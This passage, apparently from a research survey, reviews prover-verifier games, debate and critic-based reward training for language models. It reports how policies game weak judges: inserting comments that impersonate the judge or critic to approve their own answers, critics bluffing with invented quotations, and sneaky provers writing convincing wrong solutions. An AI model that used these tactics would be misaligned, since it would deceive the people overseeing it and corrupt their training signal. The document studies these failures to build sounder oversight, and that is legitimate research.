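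Flood-the-zone occurs when the prover commits first and the question comes last. Suppose half the true answers are yes. If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier learns to give "yes" a probability of 0 on every false claim, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the prover always sends the same message, the verifier's best option is to give "yes" a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss is only log 2. The prover therefore commits to messages that reveal nothing. This result depends on the prover's loss being logarithmic. If its payoff were the probability of "yes", the prover would be indifferent, because a well-calibrated verifier's average probability of "yes" equals the share of true claims whatever the messages reveal.

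When the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, a sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores every message. The verifier does best to ignore noise, and the prover loses nothing by sending noise to a verifier that ignores it, so neither can introduce a protocol alone.

This leaves the orders in which the verifier commits first, without knowing the question. The proof assumes that the verifier can choose a sound and complete rule, v\*. If it commits to v\*, the prover's best response is to send a valid proof whenever one exists, and when none exists, no message helps the prover. The verifier makes no errors and neither player can improve, so this is an equilibrium.

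Conversely, suppose the verifier commits to a flawed rule, one that either rejects every message on some true claim or accepts some message on a false one. A prover that moves second will find any message that fools the verifier, so the verifier incurs a loss either way. Switching to v\* would remove the loss, because the prover would respond with valid proofs, so a flawed rule can't be part of an equilibrium. This argument fails when the players commit together, because a verifier that switches to v\* still faces a prover sending noise.

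The theorem shows that if the set of possible verifiers contains a sound one, and the prover finds every exploit, an accuracy payoff selects a sound verifier. It doesn't show whether a sound verifier exists for a given task or whether training finds it. On a toy task, Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the sound protocol when both players learn at once and the verifier learns much faster. When the prover leads, gradient descent ends with messages that carry no information.

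### Attacking the frozen verifier

The toy task was also their first experiment. The answer is a hidden bit, and the prover chooses one of 16 messages. It can't send "1" when the bit is 0 or "0" when the bit is 1, so the message "1" proves that the bit is 1. In the other experiment, the players receive a 10 × 10 image containing one small plus sign, and the question is whether the plus is a particular colour. The verifier can examine only parts of the image, so it relies on the prover to tell it where to look.

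The networks learned a sensible protocol for the images. The prover sent the position of the plus if it had the right colour, and otherwise the position of the most convincing patch it could find. The verifier looked at that position, accepting in the first case and rejecting in the second.

As described earlier, Anil and colleagues froze the verifiers and attacked them. The ones trained against a prover that always argued for "yes" withstood the attacks, while the ones trained with a cooperative prover didn't. All of them still accepted every true claim, so they differed only in soundness. The cooperative prover had argued for "yes" only when "yes" was true, so always accepting its arguments had been a perfect strategy during training.

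The paper gives the cooperative verifiers a precision of 0. But half the claims were true and these verifiers accepted all the true ones, so their precision can't have been 0. The figures make sense as specificity, the share of false claims a verifier rejects, and the paper also uses that word for them.

The comparison is good evidence that the verifier needs some conflict, but weaker evidence about reliability. For the image task, Anil and colleagues report the best of four random seeds, at the point in training where the frozen verifier performed best, because its performance fluctuated throughout. Someone without true labels couldn't have identified that point.

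### When the policy chooses the answer

In the prover-verifier game, the question determines whether "yes" is true, whatever the prover does. When a policy answers an open prompt, however, correctness depends on which answer it chooses. A grader rewarded for accuracy can then avoid errors without learning to grade, as long as the policy gives only answers that the grader already scores correctly.

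In the three-answer example, with its gold rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, this can leave the policy stuck on the worst answer. Suppose the grader can give any score between 0 and 1 and earns the same accuracy payoff as before, measured only on the answers the policy produces. Suppose also that the policy always gives Trick and the grader scores every answer 0. Trick is worth 0, so the grader makes no error and can't improve. The policy can't improve either, because all answers score the same. This is a Nash equilibrium with perfect measured accuracy and a gold reward of 0.

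In another equilibrium, the grader scores Partial at 0.6, Right at 0.3 and Trick at 0.2. The policy gives Partial, the grader scores it correctly, and neither player has a reason to change. The gold reward is 0.6, slightly below the reference policy's 0.62. A fresh policy trained on these frozen scores would also give Partial, so the grader fails even the weak test. Any of the three answers can be an equilibrium, provided the grader scores it correctly and scores the others no higher. This is the coordination problem again. The grader undervalues Right, so the policy never tries it and the grader never corrects the score.

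Moving first doesn't help the grader here. If it commits to the scores that favour Partial, the policy gives Partial, and if it commits to the gold rewards, the policy gives Right. The grader's error is 0 in both cases, so both are Stackelberg equilibria, and an accuracy payoff gives the grader no reason to prefer the one where the policy gives Right.

The remedy is to measure the grader's accuracy on a distribution that includes every answer, even those the policy doesn't currently give. If errors are weighted by how often the reference policy gives each answer, scoring everything 0 has an average squared error of 0.45, and the scores that favour Partial have an average squared error of 0.10. Only the gold rewards have an error of 0, so the grader adopts them and the policy gives Right.

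This requires a gold label for every answer, including Trick, before any policy has begun to exploit it. That is easy with three answers, but a language model can produce vastly more, and ordinary reward modelling labels only a small sample of them. The starting policy that Lyu and colleagues used almost never produced the worthless answers that other runs learned to exploit, so a grader could misjudge all of those answers with almost no effect on its measured accuracy. Retraining the grader on the policy's own answers provides labels for the kinds of answers the policy has come to give. A later section examines the consequences.

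### Helpful and sneaky provers

Another way to cover the wrong answers is to add a player that produces them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this with models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems with known answers. One language model plays either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its prompt. In both roles it should convince a smaller verifier, using correct solutions when helpful and incorrect ones when sneaky.

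In their theory, the prover gets a higher payoff for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, its payoff rises with the verifier's score. The verifier's payoff depends on how well it predicts correctness over an even mixture of helpful and sneaky solutions.

In the three-answer example, suppose Right is correct and the other two answers are wrong. The helpful prover gives Right, and the sneaky prover gives whichever of Partial and Trick scores higher. To avoid errors, the verifier must score Right 1 and the sneaky prover's choice 0. Because that choice is the highest-scoring wrong answer, the other must also score 0. Both bad equilibria disappear, even when the players move simultaneously, and the resulting verifier is strongly unexploitable. The game still uses the gold reward, because each prover's payoff depends on whether its solution is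 really correct.

Kirchner and colleagues prove a theorem like the earlier one. If the verifier moves first, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to an equilibrium. Completeness is more demanding here because the helpful prover must give a correct and convincing solution to every problem. The proof assumes that the provers can be any function from problems to solutions, but actual language models can't represent every such function.

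Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. In each round, a new verifier learns from equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions by the starting model and all the earlier provers. The prover then trains against that verifier by reinforcement learning, on a separate half of the problems. The reward that followed the theorem most closely worked worse than one that departed from it. The better reward gave −1 to any solution that scored below its batch average, whether or not the solution fitted the prover's role. This put more weight on being convincing.

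Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from style. If helpful and sneaky solutions look different, a verifier can predict correctness by recognising which role wrote the solution, without checking the mathematics. Under both rewards, a small classifier trained to guess the role was almost perfect at the end of the first round. By the last round, its guesses were close to chance with the better reward but still accurate with the other. Rewarding a verifier for accuracy can therefore fail even when the training data include many deliberate errors, if those errors share a feature that is easy to detect.

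To measure soundness, they froze the verifiers and trained separate sneaky provers against them, using three attack rewards, one of which was the verifier's score. Attacks took longer to succeed in later rounds. Against verifiers with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers a tenth that size remained exploitable until the fourth round. These results are encouraging, but Kirchner and colleagues point out that the attacks are far from complete.

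Training was unstable when the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover of similar ability can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes, but they say they may have tuned those runs poorly.

They then tested whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. In the main study, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. When training rewarded only correctness, the solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge with each round. By the end, people judged them about as well as the starting model's solutions, even though the prover solved many more problems.

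The human evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. People judged its solutions less accurately in later rounds, as one would expect if the errors were growing subtler. But this comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

In an experiment closer to ordinary RLHF, Kirchner and colleagues removed the roles and rewarded the prover only with the verifier's score, while each new verifier learned from labelled samples of earlier provers' solutions. They ended each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. For most verifier sizes, this collapse took longer in later rounds, and some verifiers eventually lasted all 8,000 steps without it. But the verifiers' resistance to the sneaky attacks improved only sometimes, and people in the pilot were no better at judging the solutions. Rewarding the verifier for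 accuracy and regularly labelling new solutions therefore made it harder to exploit in the way it had already seen, though the benefits elsewhere were uncertain.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively. They attribute the gap to requiring one model to be both correct and easy to check, so they assign the two jobs to separate models.

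A solver first trains for correctness alone, and its weights are then fixed. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions for the verifier. In the faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer. In the sneaky role, it is given the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier is still rewarded for predicting correctness.

This changes the meaning of completeness. The solver is allowed to be wrong, so the verifier must accept the translated solution when the solver is right but should reject even a faithful translation when the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee prove that, when the verifier moves first, the equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator is faithful and the verifier is sound and complete.

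They used models of 7 billion parameters as solver and translator and a verifier of 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems, the accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, but its instructions included that answer and told it to end with it. The ordinary prover-verifier figure comes from Kim and Lee's own reproduction, which stopped after four rounds, while the decoupled version ran for eight. The reproduced prover also had no room to reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee concede that this may account for some of its poor accuracy.

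Kim and Lee didn't test legibility on people, and one of their sample problems gives some reason for doubt. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question is how many it lent in total. By the eighth round, the faithful translator states 42 and 126 and then gives the answer 168 without writing down the addition. The sneaky translator's version is nearly identical but ends with 126. The translations had become shorter, as they report, but both omit the one step that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

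The solver learned from an exact check of its final answers, so the verifier's score never had to serve as the reward for solving problems. Decoupling helps people or weaker models decide which answers to accept, but it doesn't give a developer a reward for training a solver on tasks without an exact check.

### A verifier that makes mistakes

All these theorems assume that some available verifier makes no errors. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) relaxes this assumption. It lets the verifier randomise and calls a protocol valid if the highest probability of rejecting a true claim plus the highest probability of accepting a false one, whatever the prover does, is less than 1. The paper shows that validity and equilibrium then no longer coincide, even when the verifier moves first.

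The cause is that the verifier's loss is an average over questions, whereas validity depends on the worst question. Here is an invented example. Of all claims, 10% are of a true kind T, 80% are of a false kind F, and 10% are of a false kind G. The verifier can mix three rules:

- reject everything
- accept T and F but reject G
- accept T and G but reject F

An even mixture of the two rules that accept T always accepts T and accepts each false kind half the time. Its worst-case errors are 0 and 0.5, so it is valid, but it is wrong half the time about F, which is common. The verifier's average loss is lowest when it mixes "reject everything" evenly with the rule that accepts T and G. It then always rejects F but accepts T and G half the time each, so its worst-case errors add up to 1 and its verdict doesn't distinguish T from G. Hammond and Adam-Day's example of an invalid equilibrium doesn't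 work as printed, because the prover sends a message that the verifier may reject when another message is certain to succeed. Their conclusion still holds in the simpler example.

Their solution replaces the averages with worst cases. The verifier minimises its worst error on true claims plus its worst error on false claims. The prover minimises the worst error on true claims minus the worst error on false ones. As before, both want low error on true claims, but they have opposite interests on false ones. A protocol is valid if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium with the verifier moving first. Training on worst cases is much harder, though, because a finite sample of questions may not contain the worst one.

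Their protocol also lets the verifier question the prover over several rounds. This helped in a task where the players had to decide whether two small networks of points have the same structure. The verifier can pick a point in one network and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. Verifiers learned to classify almost perfectly with this protocol, while one that allowed the prover only one message brought no improvement.

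Hammond and Adam-Day also tested code checking, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier had to tell working programs from copies with a subtle bug. Questioning a prover raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over that of a verifier trained alone. But part of this advantage came from a weak baseline, because the training method had taught the lone verifier to reject too often. Correcting the method raised the lone verifier's accuracy considerably and changed the accuracy of the interactive protocols only slightly. The experiments also trained on average performance, so they don't directly test the worst-case theorem.

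Sometimes a verifier can't check an answer. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had frozen language models act as prover and verifier, and measured whether accepted answers were right more often than rejected ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, the difference shrank until the verdicts were close to chance. For other tasks, someone can write the verifier by hand. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes self-proving models, which must convince a fixed, hand-specified verifier that is sound against every prover. Because this verifier doesn't learn, it needs no payoff.

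Most graders fall between these cases, where an accuracy payoff has a weakness that a zero-sum payoff doesn't. Suppose the grader in the three-answer example can't tell Right from Trick, so it must give them the same score. Even with gold labels for all the reference policy's answers, the most accurate choice is to score both 0.67 and Partial 0.6. A policy can then get the highest score by always giving Trick, which earns a gold reward of 0. If the grader scored both 0.59 instead, every policy would choose Partial, which is worth 0.6, and the average squared error would rise only from 0.067 to 0.068. A grader rewarded for accuracy alone still chooses 0.67, because its payoff doesn't depend on which mistakes a policy can exploit.

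## The case for a fixed judge between two opposed players

A grader that can't tell Right from Trick has to give them the same score, whatever its payoff. It may be able to tell them apart if another player points out what is wrong with Trick. In debate, a second trained player, the critic, reads the policy's answer and argues to a judge that it is wrong. Nobody trains the judge, and it has no payoff. If the judge's verdict gives the policy a reward of r, the critic gets 1 − r, so the zero-sum contest is between the policy and the critic.

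Suppose the judge in the three-answer example starts with the exploitable scores, and the critic can name a real flaw or bluff. The numbers are again invented.

| Answer | Judge alone | After a true objection | After a bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | no flaw to name | 0.7 |
| Partial | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Trick | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The critic picks whichever objection lowers the score most, which leaves Right with 0.7, Partial with 0.3 and Trick with 0.1. The policy's best answer is now Right, although the judge alone would still score Trick highest. If J(a, c) is the judge's score for answer a after critique c, the two players together solve

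max over a of min over c of J(a, c)

This game has the same form as the zero-sum grader limited by evidence, but here the critic can lower a score only as far as the judge will believe it. If the critic finds a bluff that brings every answer down to 0.05, all answers score the same and the policy learns nothing, as happened with the unrestricted hostile grader. If its best bluff brings Right down only to 0.2, Right still beats Trick. The judge can therefore be inaccurate, as long as it is harder to persuade against a good answer than a bad one.

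### The argument that honesty wins

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of training in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models, trained by playing against each other, take turns making statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a player who defends a false answer has to keep every part of the story consistent, while the opponent needs to refute only one part.

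The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. If a calculation runs to a thousand lines, the opponent can point to the line that is wrong, and the judge checks that line. Irving and colleagues compare this to complexity theory. A judge with limited time who sees only one player's evidence can confirm only answers that have a short proof. With two players who argue perfectly, the same judge can settle a much larger class of questions, such as who wins a board game under best play. Such questions have no short proof in general, because a winning plan must cover every possible reply, but in a debate the players need to play out only one sequence of moves.

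The result depends on perfect play. A real critic may know an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake, and a real judge may believe a false objection. Training also requires both players to try to win. If the two models cooperated to fool the judge, the verdicts would be meaningless, and Kenton and colleagues consider this a serious risk with models that are already misaligned. They hope training will begin with models that don't collude and will give those models no reason to start.

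They also keep only the policy's first answer when they deploy the model. The critic exists to produce a good training signal, so they accept that it may lie, and compare it to a lawyer who argues a case whatever the facts are. On this view, debate succeeds if the policy's answers improve, and the critic's honesty matters only if it affects those answers.

### The same judge with and without a critic

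The run in which a policy learned to exploit Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the baseline in a debate experiment. Kenton and colleagues used a private set of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, half for training and half for validation. The judge model solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of training.

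In the debate runs, one model played both the policy and the critic, under different prompts. Each player reasoned privately and then wrote a response that the judge could see. The judge gave eight independent verdicts. The policy's reward was the share in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder, so if six verdicts accepted the answer, the policy received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and lost reward for exceeding it. In a third arm, an exact answer checker replaced the judge.

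| Source of the reward | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.7263 |
| Judge with a critic | 0.7474 |
| Exact answer checker | 0.7730 |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the exact checker. That gain is only two percentage points, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Kenton and colleagues estimate a probability of 0.9987 that debate had the higher peak, but concede this is overconfident because it treats several answers to one problem as independent. They also pooled four debate runs with different word limits and prompts, and compared them with three runs of the baseline and one of the exact checker.

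After the peak, accuracy levelled off with debate but declined with the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when its verdicts always match the truth and about 0 when they are no better than guessing. The coefficient fell steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer under debate. Since the reward curve doesn't show when to stop training, a policy that stays near its peak is more useful than one that peaks slightly higher but soon declines.

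Some of this stability may come from slower learning. Training two players stably required a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the policy's answers. The paper doesn't include a run with the judge alone at the lower rate, which would show how much of the difference comes from the critic.

A stable win rate could also hide a cycle, in which each player keeps abandoning old strategies that would beat the opponent's new ones. To check, Kenton and colleagues matched each saved version of one player against versions of the other from slightly earlier and later in training, 5% of the run apart. Later versions of the critic did better for roughly the first quarter of training, and later versions of the policy for the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and no clear cycle appeared. Such close comparisons could miss a slow cycle, but the flat accuracy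 curve also suggests there wasn't one.

Two simpler remedies without a critic failed. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the policy exploited it even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. When the policy had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply.

### What the policy learned to write

Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or an imagined critic, agreeing that the solution was sound. Kenton and colleagues found such comments in about 90% of answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language, relied on unproved shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank during training from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

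In one example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters in order during the day, and the secretary mentions at lunch that letter 8 is already typed. The problem is to find how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters. The policy reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, and answered 2⁷ = 128. It also wrote that the critic could find no flaw and that the judge would follow easily. The judge accepted the answer.

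The policy's solution relied on the false assumption that letter 9 is always the first letter typed after lunch, which a critic could have pointed out in one sentence. The secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the remaining letters have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704.

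In the debate runs, the policy late in training no longer showed these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. In one example, the policy found the minimum of an expression by using a boundary value the variables could never reach. The critic explained this in under 100 words, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In another, the critic made up an objection to a correct solution about logarithms, and the judge checked the steps and rejected it.

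Persuasion also seems to transfer between problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the exact checker supplied the reward, the policy scored much higher on training problems than on new ones. With a language-model judge, this gap was much smaller. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more problem-specific. If so, a few exploitable prompts could teach a policy a trick that it uses on every prompt.

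### A critic that persuades too well

The critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every prompt, because the judge favoured long arguments. The policy's accuracy then collapsed. The three-answer example leads to the same outcome when a critic can defeat any answer, and Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models will produce it by default unless developers restrict the players.

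The word limits helped keep the game balanced by preventing padding, but they can also block a good objection, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the game, although the policy's accuracy held.

The payoff also overrode the critic's instructions. Under the default prompt, the critic was supposed to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, while under a second prompt it was supposed to make the strongest case against the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same under both prompts. A payoff of 1 − r rewards an attack even when the solution is correct. Once the critic attacks every solution, its disagreement gives the judge no information, and only the content of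 its objections can help.

The same pressure helped the policy when Kenton and colleagues told it to give a convincing wrong answer. It stopped following the instruction during training, because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and reached a similar peak accuracy. A critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors, which made the judge's verdicts worse, but the policy still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic. False objections evidently do limited harm to the policy as long as correct answers still win more often than incorrect ones.

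Wells and others (2026) found a starker form of this separation in a concurrent study that Kenton and colleagues discuss. They trained a Qwen3 policy with 30 billion parameters on school competition mathematics, using the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The policy's accuracy rose under debate and ended between the results for the judge alone and for exact checking. Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed with the policy and then attacked in the final turn, when the policy could no longer reply.

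Kenton and colleagues attribute some of the difference to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and its private reasoning was limited to 768 tokens, so either player had less to learn besides persuasion. The main comparison used one random seed, but it still shows that a policy can improve while its judge gets worse, which makes it hard to use the judge's verdicts as a sign of progress.

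### Paying the critic from the true answers

An obvious alternative is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tested this by freezing a policy, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and training only the critic, with true labels. They used two payoffs:

- B-judge: the critic decides whether the solution is correct, and gets a reward for being right.
- B-convince: the critic argues before the frozen judge, and gets a reward if the judge reaches the correct verdict.

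The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well under B-judge, but its reward rose only slowly under B-convince. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too noisy to give a clear learning signal, or too unlikely to change its initial judgment. B-convince is also harder than attacking every solution, because the critic must defend correct solutions as well as refute incorrect ones.

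These rewards measure different things, and neither can be compared with the critic's reward in the debate runs. The experiment therefore can't show which payoff would produce the best policy. It does show a bottleneck between what the critic knows and what the judge decides. It also uses true labels throughout, and a developer who has those could train the policy on them directly. B-judge is in effect the accuracy payoff for a trained verifier.

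### What the judge must be able to do

Debate might help weak judges most, because they have the most to gain, or least, because they can't follow the arguments. To test this, Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve a problem on its own. Without a critic, the policy quickly exploited this judge. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the policy rebut the critic slowed it further.

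With the rebuttal, the policy was nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as it was under the standard judge with a critic alone. The rebuttal did not help the standard judge, because a single critique already kept its performance stable.

The arguments themselves got worse. Against the weakened judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, including invented quotations from the policy's solution and false claims that the policy had misread the question. When allowed a rebuttal, the policy responded with capital letters and accusations of its own. But the judge then went back to the mathematical details, which suggests that the third turn helped mainly by stopping the judge from simply accepting the critic's word.

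Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found the same dependence on checking, without any training. One model proposes a solution and argues for it, and a critic built from the same model may agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. Because the critic has no reason to object to everything, its agreement is informative, unlike that of a critic with a payoff of 1 − r.

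The table shows how the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, changed from consultancy to debate. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict. The code problems came from programming contests, and the logic problems were the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change (points) | Checks: consultancy | Checks: debate |
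|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the last two, the critic and the judge were about equally good, and the judge checked much less once it had a critique to read, summarising the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. Because the critic had no clear advantage in the same pairings where the judge checked less, the experiment can't separate the two effects, and five pairings are too few for a general rule. Giving the judge a simpler prompt halved the gain in the first pairing, to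 7.3 points.

In the pairings that improved, most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate at which it rejected correct solutions barely changed. This kind of gain is more useful for training, because a policy learns to reproduce the wrong answers that the judge accepts. Rebuttals added almost nothing, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time.

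*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds a mathematics task and describes a capability threshold below which debate does not help the judge. The apparent conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a weaker judge gains more from extra turns disappears if what matters is the judge's willingness to check. Kenton and colleagues' judge was a capable model with little room to think, and the rebuttal prompted it to recheck the mathematics. The small judges stopped checking when a critic appeared, so more argument would not have helped them.

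### Whether the critic needs training

An early result favoured training the critic, though training might be unnecessary if one good critique supplies most of the benefit. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, assigning each debater a side to defend. A judge that had never trained on their transcripts was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the initial ones. Consultants trained the same way to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

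But the judge was almost as accurate when it read arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, who didn't see each other's arguments. Reading the case for both sides therefore seems to have helped more than reading each side's rebuttal of the other.

The strongest evidence against training the critic comes from Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). To imitate training with less compute, the group sampled 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. It then selected the solutions that the judge scored highest and, separately, the critiques that lowered those scores most. This let the group optimize one player while leaving the other unchanged.

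On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered true accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference in any of the three domains tested. Rebuttals helped on programming and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where longer reasoning by the policy worked better than debate.

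Arcadia Alignment acknowledges limits to this finding. The main comparison covers 28 questions, and the critics had no private reasoning. They often raised objections and then withdrew them, which made the judge doubt the valid ones. Selecting among samples also can't reproduce habits that a model acquires over thousands of different questions, such as the impersonation that came to appear in nearly all of the baseline policy's answers in the DeepMind experiment.

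Kenton and colleagues report the opposite result from actual training. In preliminary runs with a frozen critic, the policy did about as well as or worse than it did with the judge alone, and they conclude that the critic has to train alongside the policy. A policy that keeps training can learn which objections a frozen critic never makes. A developer who reused the final judge and critic as a fixed reward for new policies would face the same problem.

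### Paying for probabilities instead of objections

A dishonest player can present a long argument in which some step must be wrong, although neither side can say which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Under the ordinary payoff, the critic loses unless it finds the wrong step or bluffs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras address this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

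A simplified payoff, invented for this report, shows why this helps. Suppose an argument has ten smaller claims, and both players know that exactly one is false but not which one. An ordinary critic who names one at random is right 10% of the time. An estimator can instead give each claim a 0.9 probability of being true. The prover then says whether a probability p is too low or too high. Its payoff is y − p if it says too low and p − y if it says too high, where y is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 otherwise. The estimator's payoff is the negative of the prover's.

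Since the prover doesn't know which claim is false, its expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 either way. The probabilities add up to nine true claims out of ten, so the judge can see that the argument probably fails, even though nobody has found the flaw. An estimator that attacked every claim by giving it a probability of 0 would lose 0.9 on average. The payoff is still zero-sum, but it rewards the estimator for probabilities that the prover can't correct.

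The protection weakens as arguments get longer. With a thousand smaller claims, the honest estimate for each is 0.999. If the estimator said 1, the prover would gain only 0.001 on average by objecting, which is too small a difference to train on. The theory therefore assumes stability, meaning that the conclusion does not depend on such small changes in the probabilities. Under that assumption, an honest player can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

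Results with real models have been discouraging so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models on the prover-estimator game, with checkable questions about long texts. Although they matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions as closely as they could, they describe the outcome as a failure of incentives.

### Paying only for flaws that check out

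Another way to remove the reward for bluffing is to verify the critic's claims. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic names one specific way the answer may fail, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that makes a program crash. An outside validator, such as a fact-checking tool or a test run of the program, then checks for that failure. If the validator confirms it, the critic gets 1 and the policy gets 0. If the answer passes or the critic's test is invalid, the scores are reversed.

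The mathematics starts from an answer that counts as correct only if it meets every requirement. If R(c) is 1 when the answer meets requirement c and 0 when it doesn't, the gold reward is the minimum of R(c) over all requirements. Checking every one is expensive for a biography and impossible for a program with unlimited possible inputs. So the critic searches for the minimum, and training becomes

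max over policies of min over critics of E[R(c)]

This matches the original goal if the critic always finds a failing requirement when one exists, but a real critic sometimes misses one. If a biography contains one false statement and the critic finds it 60% of the time, the policy still earns 0.4 on average for an answer whose gold reward is 0. As long as the validator is reliable, though, the reward can be too high but never too low. A fully correct answer always earns 1, however forceful the critic is, so the critic gains nothing by bluffing.

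Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to write eight-sentence biographies. Their method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% with about 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 439,000 checks, and training on a fixed reward model reached 72.3%. On programming tasks, their method beat training on complete test suites by about one point on average, with 2% to 3% as many test runs. One weakness of the biography result, which the programming benchmarks don't share, is that the tool that measured final accuracy was also the validator in training.

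They then varied the critic and the validator, using a smaller model on the same biography task:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With random verdicts, training left the policy slightly worse than no training did. With a frozen critic, the share of correct facts was highest, but partly because the policy wrote fewer facts. On programming tasks, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within three rounds, as the policy learned to avoid what the critic usually flagged. With a trained critic, the share stayed above 39%. These results directly measure a policy exploiting a fixed critic, and they support Kenton and colleagues' view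 that the critic needs to be trained.

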